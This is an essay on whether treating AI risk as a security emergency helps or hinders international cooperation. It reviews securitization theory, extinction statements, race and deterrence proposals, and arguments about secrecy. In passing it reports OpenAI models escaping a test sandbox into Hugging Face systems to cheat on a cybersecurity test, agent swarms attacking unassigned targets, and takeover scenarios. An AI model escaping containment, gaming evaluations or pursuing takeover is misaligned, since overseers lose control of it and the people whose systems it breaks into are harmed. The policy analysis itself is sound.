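# Does treating AI risk as a security emergency help or harm international cooperation?

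## What it means to securitize AI risk, and how its effects can be judged

Since 2023, AI researchers, heads of AI companies and some governments have described advanced AI as a threat to survival. They may mean that an AI system beyond human control might end humanity, or that a nation might not survive if a rival builds stronger systems first. Scholars of international relations call this securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, and having others accept that, so that exceptional measures become legitimate. Some people who want limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) think states will agree to them only if they see an emergency. Others expect emergency talk to bring secrecy and military programmes, and to speed up the contest between the United States and China. Both camps appeal to history, but governments rarely become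 alarmed without having other reasons to act, so the effect of the alarm itself is hard to judge.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

Securitization theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars associated with the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave it its standard form in *Security* (1998), when their colleagues were debating whether "security" should mean only the military defence of the state or also cover poverty, human rights and the environment. The three kept the traditional focus on survival and asked how people come to treat a military, political, economic, societal or environmental problem as a matter of survival.

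In securitization theory, people turn an issue into a security matter by speaking. The philosopher J. L. Austin had pointed out that some sentences perform an action. For example, saying "I do" at a wedding is part of getting married. In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver applied this idea to security, arguing that an official who calls something a security matter claims a special right to use any means needed to stop it. The number of deaths a threat causes need not determine whether it is treated this way. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, illustrates this with road accidents, which kill far more people each year than terrorists do. Governments handle road accidents as ordinary policy, but since September 2001 they have cited terrorism to justify surveillance and wars.

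In securitization theory, a securitizing actor, usually someone with authority, makes a securitizing move by declaring that something faces a threat to its existence. The thing said to be under threat is called the referent object, and is traditionally the state. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde summarize the typical claim as "If we do not tackle this problem, everything else will be irrelevant". If the audience does not accept the claim, the actor has made a securitizing move but has not securitized the issue. *Securitization theory and securitization studies* (Taureck, 2006) follows their 1998 book in listing three steps to success: an actor identifies an existential threat, emergency action follows, and the actor breaks free of rules that would otherwise bind it. "Emergency framing" refers to the language itself, whether or not anybody accepts it.

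A real danger, such as an asteroid on course for Earth, would be securitized through the same steps as an invented plot, so the theory cannot be used to judge whether AI could cause human extinction. Wæver regards security talk as a sign that normal politics has failed, and he favours desecuritization, which means moving an issue out of emergency politics and back into ordinary bargaining. Taureck argues that an analyst can use the theory to trace what security talk does without sharing this preference. Some critics reject the preference because, according to Critical Legal Thinking, they hold that climate change is grave enough to deserve securitizing.

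The best-known securitizing move about AI is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It declares that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) reported over 300 signatories that day. The list on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not Meta's leaders. It also includes Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a research chief from the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence.

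The theory's terms fit the statement fairly well. The signatories are the securitizing actors, humanity is the referent object, and the threat is extinction. But the statement proposes no emergency measure, its preamble claims only to "open up discussion", and it addresses no particular audience. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) partly fills these gaps. In it, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, calls on the AI industry and governments around the world to confront the risk, and argues that since the world has cooperated over nuclear war, it should make the same effort here. The statement is therefore a securitizing move without a specific request. Whether any government accepted it has to be judged from the summits and talks that followed.

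Acceptance is also the weakest part of the theory. In the 1998 book, a claim needs only enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, and *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a survey of the field, points out that nobody has settled how to recognise resonance. A claim may also have several audiences that disagree. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public but won the vote in Parliament, which was what he needed. For an international agreement on AI, the audience that matters includes at least two governments that distrust each other, and a speech that persuades one may put off the other.

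### Humanity or the nation

The effects of securitizing AI risk depend heavily on who is said to be in danger. In humanity securitization, the threat is to all humankind, including rivals. The extinction statement is the clearest AI example. In national securitization, the threat is to one's own state and usually comes from another state. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) uses the example of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He writes of protecting the "free world", with the United States as its representative and China as the chief rival. Someone who believes the extinction statement has a reason to want Chinese laboratories to be careful, while someone who believes Aschenbrenner has a reason to want American laboratories to be ahead.

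Buzan and Wæver later coined the word macrosecuritization for securitization above the level of the state. It succeeds only if the great powers accept it, since no world government exists to act for humanity. Wæver's own early essay gives reason to doubt that this can happen often. He argued there that the concept of security has historically concerned states that threaten one another and defend their sovereignty. Anyone who invokes it therefore evokes threat and defence and gives the state a leading role, whatever their intentions. Buzan and Wæver added in 2009 that nations hold people's loyalty more durably than humanity does, perhaps because a nation has an obvious outsider to define itself against. The political scientist Nathan Sears based his theory of why macrosecuritization fails on this pull towards the nation.

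The two kinds of framing sometimes work together. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine a state that fears AI-assisted biological weapons and therefore limits what its own developers' models can do in biology. The state acts to protect itself, but its neighbours also become safer. They conclude that the referent object, or who is threatened, matters less than how a speaker frames the threat and what measures a government then takes. This is a real objection to sorting statements only by who is threatened, because a government that fears the technology and one that fears a competitor may both talk of national security and then do opposite things.

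Many warnings about AI do not frame it as an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded twenty-five American texts and found two vocabularies. The language of emergency is used to name an adversary and call for urgent, exceptional action, while the language of risk is used to describe harm as a possibility to manage through monitoring and rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly uses the language of risk, with "regulation" accounting for 20.32% of the coded passages and "militarization" for 1.60%. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the President and Congress, the shares were 3.34% and 10.67%, and the report mentioned China 696 times. These counts measure officials' choice of words, not whether anyone accepted their claims, and because every text was American, they don't cover how Chinese officials frame AI.

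### The security dilemma

Critics of national securitization worry mainly about the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz described in 1950. One state takes steps to protect itself, and other states take precautions of their own because they cannot tell whether those steps are defensive. Even if no state wants war or an advantage, the first state ends up feeling less safe than when it started.

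AI lends itself to security dilemmas. Suppose a government builds a large computing centre to find holes in its own networks before an enemy does. A rival sees a centre that could equally well train a system to attack networks. It cannot inspect the software, and waiting is risky, so it builds a larger centre and perhaps spends less time testing what it trains there. The first government now faces the threat it feared. In the worst case that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider, a state about to fall hopelessly behind might strike the leader's data centres.

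Emergency framing can feed this loop at two points. At home, it loosens the limits on spending and secrecy. Abroad, a speech that calls a rival a mortal threat gives the rival's planners evidence of the speaker's intentions. But the loop can also run without such rhetoric, because uncertainty about another state's purposes is enough to start it. Anyone who blames a race on rhetoric therefore has to show that the rhetoric contributed something beyond that uncertainty. Advocates of humanity securitization hope that a shared danger will give both sides a motive to reduce the uncertainty by letting each other see more of what they are doing. A suspicious government may instead see the shared danger as a pretext used by whichever side is ahead.

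### Four measures of cooperation

"Cooperation" is too loose a word to test anything with. Four outcomes are specific enough to look for in the historical record.

Binding limits are legal obligations on states not to build, train or deploy something. Summit declarations and company pledges do not qualify. Money means funds that governments commit to reducing the shared danger, such as funding for AI safety research or an international inspectorate. Alarm can also lead governments to spend heavily on beating a rival, but that spending counts as harm to cooperation.

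Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, which can include on-site inspections. Information exchange is broader and can happen without a treaty. Governments, companies or scientists tell each other about accidents, dangerous capabilities and safety methods. This can be difficult, however. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes Jeffrey Ding's work on American cooperation with Russia and China over nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information while helping the other.

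Alarm could push these four in different directions. Exceptional measures typically include secrecy, which makes it easier to fund a programme quickly but harder to let foreigners examine it. A government might respond to an AI emergency by tripling its safety budget and classifying the results. Funding would then rise while the exchange of information suffered, so whether the response counted as a success would depend on which of the two was measured.

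### The problem of cause

Alarm tends to rise when danger or rivalry rises, which makes its own effects hard to isolate. Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident, ministers in two countries speak of an emergency, and a year later their governments agree to report such accidents to each other. The speeches may have led to the agreement, or the accident may have led to both by showing each government that the other's failures could hurt it. Now suppose one country makes a breakthrough, politicians in a rival country declare the nation in peril, and spending on military AI doubles. The speeches may have caused the increase, but the breakthrough would have frightened the rival's generals anyway.

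A policy decision can also lead to emergency language. Wæver warned that power holders can always use securitization to gain control of an issue. A government that has already decided on an export ban or a secret programme has every reason to describe it as an emergency measure. The emergency language then appears just before the policy, so an observer may mistake it for the cause.

Because it is hard to observe whether an audience has accepted a security claim, some scholars treat a change of policy as the sign that it has. That may be a reasonable way to identify securitization, but the theory then cannot explain the policy change, because every securitization includes one by definition. A contributor to the political science blog Duck of Minerva made the broader criticism that securitization describes a process and falls well short of a full causal theory.

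Some evidence can still help show whether a measure came from the alarm or from the rivalry. Researchers can check whether officials drafted it before the alarm began. Private papers sometimes show what negotiators feared when they were not trying to impress the public. Comparisons help most, where they exist, either between two periods of similar rivalry in which leaders talked differently or between two similar alarms, only one of which came during a great-power contest. The content of a measure can also suggest its origin. An agreement that protects both sides from a shared accident risk looks like a response to that danger, while one that merely preserves the leading side's advantage looks like a product of the rivalry.

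### What nuclear weapons and disease can show

Nearly everyone, including Hendrycks, uses nuclear weapons as the precedent for AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and she defends the practice despite the large differences between the technologies. Nuclear history offers concepts such as deterrence, warnings about schemes that failed, and a reminder that serious officials once discussed handing dangerous technology to an international body. Hatz included only works that set out to learn from the comparison, so her sample leans towards people who find it useful, but she still lists many limits to it.

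Nuclear history is a single case. It can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that alarm always prevents agreement, and it can show in detail how a mechanism such as secrecy worked, but it cannot show how often alarm leads to treaties. The nuclear case also differs from AI. Governments controlled the bomb from early on, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. Inspectors can look for uranium because it is physical and radioactive. Chips are much harder to detect, and once someone has copied a trained model there may be nothing left to inspect. After Hiroshima, governments knew the bomb worked, while experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

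Disease outbreaks recur, so they provide repeated cases that nuclear history lacks. Governments have treated some outbreaks as security emergencies and others as routine public health, which makes it possible to compare what happened to budgets and data sharing. The comparison with AI is limited because frontier AI brings its owners revenue and possibly military power along with the danger, while a virus is not a strategic asset unless a state has made it a weapon. A country that reports an outbreak may lose tourists and trade but rarely gives away a military advantage, whereas a government that reports how its best AI system failed may reveal to a rival how the system works.

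## The case that emergency framing makes cooperation possible

People who want to raise the alarm about AI usually start by arguing that it is advancing faster than governments act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. He notes that in four years AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the large AI companies. If governments keep to their ordinary pace, the systems they want to limit will exist before they agree on how to limit them. On this view, treating AI risk as an emergency makes governments act faster.

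### How alarm is supposed to lead to agreement

Advocates have not written the argument down in one place, but between them they describe five steps:

1. Alarm brings the issue to heads of government. Limits on AI affect trade, defence and some of the country's largest companies, and nobody below that level can weigh all of these against one another.
2. Leaders who treat AI as a matter of survival can override the companies and legislators who would normally block them.
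3. Money follows. A treasury that would haggle for years over a research budget pays quickly for protection from a catastrophe.
4. Governments and companies accept inspections they would otherwise refuse, because losing a trade secret looks minor beside the danger.
5. The rivals stop asking which of them gains more. If a runaway system would ruin both, each benefits from the other's caution.

The case depends on that change in what the rivals want. A president's attention, quick money and obedient companies would help an arms race just as much, so alarm only speeds up the race unless both sides come to fear the technology more than they fear each other. Advocates often cite nuclear arms control as an example of enemies coming to share such a fear.

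Advocates differ over whether to appeal to humanity or to the nation. Those who appeal to the nation expect a strong country to bargain its rival into restraint.

### Appeals to humanity

Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, gave the appeal to humanity a theory. He was concerned with human-made threats that could bring down civilization or, at worst, end the species. He argued that national security handles these threats badly because it protects one state, and pursuing it can make them worse. He also thought that protecting individual people, the aim of what scholars call human security, was not enough. Under "existential security", policy protects humankind as a whole, across generations. States do this by restraining themselves together and becoming more resilient, and they share the work with global institutions. Sears was asking governments to change what they count as security,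 a more basic request than any single treaty. He was not optimistic that they would, as his later theory of why macrosecuritization fails shows.

The 2026 appeals are more practical. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Employees of the leading AI companies then published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), which the newsletter writer thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that once AI automates AI research, progress may outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop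 the technical and governance tools" for pacing that progress, but they do not ask anybody to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, though the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, pointed out that it did not define the pacing mechanisms.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of extinction, thought the letter far too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, officials would close it at once, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the better commutes. thezvi agrees that the wording plays the danger down, but thinks so many people signed because it was mild. If he is right, the letter's broad support is weak evidence for emergency framing, because its signatories, though alarmed, won colleagues over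 by describing a risk and asking for preparation.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for pacing AI development. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in showed a swarm of AI agents attacking targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, permanently. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did, and governments would require it of Anthropic's competitors. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to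 coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation to match. It would require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety but, despite his appeal to humanity, to keep its export controls on China.

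Paul Christiano is blunter. He helped invent the training method behind today's chatbots, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and until this year headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be as helpless to stop them as a person trying to stop the US military. He thinks the odds of a takeover would be something like 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He calls for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, and thinks developers should probably slow down now.

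In an interview summarized in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), Christiano argues that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, there is a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen. The company would then have to choose between racing and watching others use its work. He therefore favours pausing progress on the underlying algorithms early, until security and safety methods are ready.

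### Appeals to the nation

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" (2024) is the best-known emergency appeal on behalf of one country. He expected AI to match human AI researchers by about 2027 and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to follow soon after, giving whoever built it first a decisive military advantage. He wanted the United States to protect its laboratories from Chinese spies, build the largest computing centres at home, and eventually move the work into a government project.

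Aschenbrenner did not expect a treaty on superintelligence between equal powers to hold. The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept enough warheads to deter the other, so cheating by a few hundred would have gained little. But a state that cheated on a ban on superintelligence might win outright. He therefore proposed bargaining only once the American lead was beyond doubt. A coalition of democracies would then offer other countries the civilian benefits of AI in return for not building superintelligence themselves, and would promise China not to interfere in its affairs. He expected China to accept because it could no longer win. A large lead would also give the United States time to spend months checking that its systems were safe.

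*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a different route to restraint. Dan Hendrycks, who had promoted the 2023 extinction statement, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state watching a rival approach superintelligence has a reason to stop the project, because the rival can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone may die if it loses control. The watching state could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then mount open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them. They think sabotage is much easier than defence because data centres are large and hard to hide or protect.

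They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which an attacker could expect to be destroyed in retaliation. They think it already describes the position of the great powers. A government that expects its rivals to sabotage any rush to build superintelligence has little to gain from starting one, so it has reason to hold back even without goodwill. To keep the stand-off stable, they want governments to make clear which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from ordinary commercial work. Rivals could also cooperate to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, since neither side gains if terrorists get them.

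Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a crash programme like the one Aschenbrenner expects, because China would notice it and act before it lost. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) similarly doubts that offering terms from a commanding lead would work. He argues that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States threaten China with throttling, then drop the threat in exchange for a deal in which both sides pace their AI.

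These proposals depend on facts that nobody has established. For MAIM to work, spies have to find the dangerous project in time and recognize the danger, and sabotage has to delay it by more than a few weeks. Leaders must also believe superintelligence is close, or they will not risk a war over a data centre. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing models from American companies. If it is, each side's projects may be visible enough for deterrence, but the commanding lead Aschenbrenner wants would be very hard to keep.

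### What the steps assume

Warnings about AI reach heads of government. Geoffrey Hinton was due to brief the EU's 27 leaders in Dublin in November 2026, at their first summit devoted to AI. He planned to tell them that Christiano thinks AI could become smarter than people within 18 months, a prospect he called terrifying. But according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026), the leaders had come mostly to talk about catching up with the United States and China, and the other opening guest, the head of the French AI company Mistral, was there to discuss Europe's competitiveness. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump turned down Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". In these cases, many leaders seem to have taken the warnings as a reason to compete.

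The industry veto has weakened, though not exactly because alarm overrode it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that would all be safer if all slowed down, but that each fear going first. As an example of that fear's effect, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Many people in the industry would therefore welcome rules that bind everyone at once. Even so, only about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the July letter, according to a count quoted by thezvi, and they signed in support of preparation. How their companies would respond to a limit that cost them revenue is still unknown.

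The obstacle in Congress is the number of votes needed. Wiblin reports that after the November 2026 elections the Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House of Representatives. He thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even a united Democratic party would need eleven Republican senators and up to forty Republican representatives. A treaty also needs two-thirds of the Senate. Alarm about AI has not yet shifted that many votes. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called the summer's incidents a "warning shot", but federal bills on reporting such incidents had stalled.

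Voters may also not need to see an emergency before they support limits on AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and lists ordinary reasons they might have, such as lost jobs, inequality and the electricity that data centres use. A politician could win a majority for limits by appealing to those worries, without mentioning extinction. This weakens the claim that emergency framing is necessary. The framing may still help, particularly in building support for an agreement that also binds China, since fear of losing jobs gives Americans no reason to want Chinese laboratories to be careful.

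So far, funding offers little evidence that emergency framing makes cooperation possible. The main American agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. Yet American developers released 59 notable models last year, and British developers released one. Europe has promised to mobilize €200 billion for AI, but the aim is to catch up, so that money does not count as cooperation.

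Inspection has moved further, at least inside companies. Anthropic has begun work with embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares with the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and OpenAI has promised to admit them too. But letting in an evaluator from one's own country is much easier than letting in a rival state's inspector, and willingness to do the first may not extend to the second. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk, predict that an AI disaster with a large death toll will send Trump straight to Xi to negotiate a slowdown. Jeremie Harris adds that nobody today has the technology to verify that China has stopped. If the disaster came before such technology existed, two frightened leaders might agree on a limit that neither could check. This is a good argument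 for building the tools in advance, as the July letter requests.

The shift from relative gain to shared loss demands the most from both governments. Each must believe that the danger is real and that it comes more from the technology than from the other side's victory. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too, so fear alone would not be enough. China's initial response was hostile. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. That reading had some basis, since TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei's wish to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible".

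Evidence could in principle show whether leaders hold these beliefs, but not how a leader ought to weigh a small chance of human extinction against a larger chance of living under a rival's power, or whether either danger justifies bypassing a legislature. Data will not soon resolve the dispute over the size of the risk either. Christiano himself says that there are no comparable past events from which to calculate it, and that any figure is somebody's subjective opinion.

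American officials who refuse to slow down without China may also be overestimating how much of their lead they would lose. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow American work closely. They learn from American models, for instance by training their own on the answers those models give. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new material to learn from, so the gap might barely change. Limits on American computing power would reduce the lead more, though probably not eliminate it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, takes a similar view in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, saying that the United States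 should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. If these views are right, the United States could start slowing down even if China's leaders were not yet alarmed about AI.

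## The case that emergency framing breeds secrecy and racing

Critics of emergency framing would rather handle most problems through ordinary politics, where a minister who wants a new rule has to produce evidence, hear from the people it would hurt, and accept that the next government may repeal it. This process is slow, but it is how governments discover their mistakes. Once a minister says that survival is at stake, anyone who asks for evidence can look disloyal, and fewer people are in a position to notice if the minister is wrong.

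Wæver, who favours returning issues to ordinary politics, also warned that security talk evokes enemies and puts the state in charge. In *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?*, Hobson and Corry (2023) describe how states, above all the United States, replaced ministries of war with institutions of "national security" from around 1940. The word "security" still divided the world into "us" and "them". A researcher who calls AI a security problem may be thinking of an accident that would hurt everyone, but the officials who then take charge work in institutions built to deal with enemies.

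Wæver argues that governments should, by default, handle problems through normal politics rather than as security emergencies. His argument leaves open what they should do about a danger that develops faster than legislatures can act, and Amodei and Christiano see AI as such a danger.

### From a named threat to a faster race

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AI that does most cognitive tasks as well as the most competent people). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the recommendation as a sign that the idea of an AI race has taken hold in the United States.

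A programme on that model would be secret, because a rival could copy whatever the government published. Staff would need security clearances, academics and foreign safety researchers could no longer test the systems, and most legislators would vote to fund work they were not allowed to see. This is still a prediction for AI. Private companies build most frontier systems and sell access to them, and one recent alarm led to more openness, with Anthropic giving outside evaluators access. But Anthropic was warning about the technology, whereas critics expect secrecy mainly when a government warns about another country.

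Secrecy then affects how the rival plans. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that even its developers measure its abilities poorly. Two governments could therefore disagree about which is ahead and go to war, each expecting to win. One could also enter a crisis unaware that the other had already broken into its computer systems. Some analysts fear that AI systems could locate the submarines and mobile launchers that nuclear deterrence depends on. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such systems, but Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack.

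A government that thinks it may be behind also has a reason to skip safety tests. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were losing chose the unsafe option more often. Their general appetite for risk alone did not explain the pattern. The players had far less to lose than a government does, so the result suggests the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size.

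Once both governments are cutting tests to go faster, each can cite the other as the reason. Advocates of racing treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes this, arguing that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If China would slow down when the United States did, American racing would be part of the reason China races.

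Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing to superintelligence contradicts itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. But these assumptions also imply a war between great powers, because a state would have every reason to attack a rival before the rival gained such an advantage. They add that a race would raise the risk of losing control of the system and of undermining liberal democracy at home.

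### What race talk does to rules

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned about describing AI development as a race. They considered the dangers of both the rhetoric and a real race, including pressure to cut corners on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage collaboration. But they granted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the field.

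The story of an AI race has since become an argument against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". This argument is a clear case of national securitization, with the removal of rules as the exceptional measure.

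In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He doesn't dispute that countries are competing, but asks whether giving up safety rules would achieve the policy's own aim of making a country safer. He tests three promises the policy depends on.

- Deregulation is supposed to produce a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI abilities spread too quickly, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.
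- It is supposed to speed up innovation. He argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD.
- It is supposed to improve national security. He expects it to help adversaries spread disinformation now, to put biological weapons within more people's reach later, and finally to hurry governments into deploying systems that nobody can control.

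His answer on the lasting lead is the strongest, since a government that gives up safeguards for a few months' advantage ends up with neither. But it doesn't fully answer Aschenbrenner's argument, because if AI can improve itself rapidly, a few months might be decisive, and a shrinking gap between today's products can't rule that out. The comparison with cars is weaker, because a carmaker can meet an emissions limit by designing a better engine, whereas a binding limit on frontier AI might prohibit the product itself.

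Abiri also argues that governments will sign only declarations that don't constrain them if they think any rule helps their rivals, so the logic that weakens domestic law also keeps countries from accepting binding limits. Supporters of a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it did not become law. Abiri thinks the idea of an AI race survives partly because it suits companies that already wanted fewer rules and less accountability, and politicians who like a simple story.

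### Lower thresholds in defence

Weapons and other military systems have to meet safety standards too. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, examine how talk of a race affects those standards. They focus on the risk threshold, the level of danger above which somebody has to act.

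Khlaaf and Myers West start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he thought was similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. He held that in a democracy engineers should measure the danger and society, through its institutions, should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organizations now do both jobs, and justify looser standards by pointing to competition with China and the risk of extinction. In the process, they say, terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" (a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose) have lost much of their engineering meaning.

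Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. On an individual scale, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Autocracies and military organizations lean towards a societal scale, which gives more weight to preserving the regime. Khlaaf and Myers West think the push for military AI is moving the United States towards the societal scale without any public debate. They add that the push may defeat its own purpose, because adversaries can exploit unreliable models once the armed forces depend on them.

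The Cold War comparison supports only part of Khlaaf and Myers West's case. Starr developed his methods during a nuclear arms race and believed President Truman was right to use the bomb on Japan. Fear of a powerful enemy therefore did not prevent strict thresholds, which undermines both the excuse that rivalry rules them out and any general rule that emergency language weakens them. Who sets the threshold seems to matter at least as much as the language, and no international body has yet agreed on one for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West also group warnings of extinction with talk of beating China, although many people who give those warnings, including Christiano, want stricter standards.

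### Speaking for humanity

Hobson and Corry think there is a danger even in warnings on behalf of all humankind, which seem to escape most of these objections because they name no enemy. In their commentary on Sears's proposal for "existential security", they ask who would decide what humanity needs. Without a world government, that decision would probably fall to the states and experts who already hold power. They fear that "a global security elite" would pursue existential security through the existing hierarchy of nations.

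Hobson and Corry give two reasons for expecting this. The first is that people who claimed to speak for humanity or civilization have often left some humans out, and governments have justified wars as the protection of human life. The second is that emergency measures against a direct, close threat can end when the threat does, but measures against risks have no natural stopping point, because conditions that might lead to harm one day are everywhere. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading to global surveillance and preemptive policing.

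For AI, this objection applies most to inspection. An international body that could inspect every large data centre would have great power over countries that build no frontier AI and had little say in the body's rules. Hobson and Corry do not show that leaving each state to protect itself would be safer. Their objection is a reason to ask who controls an inspectorate and when its powers expire, both of which a treaty could specify.

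### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) expresses the fear of a reckless race as a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set by chance between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so caution lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Skill decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by being careless when μ is small.

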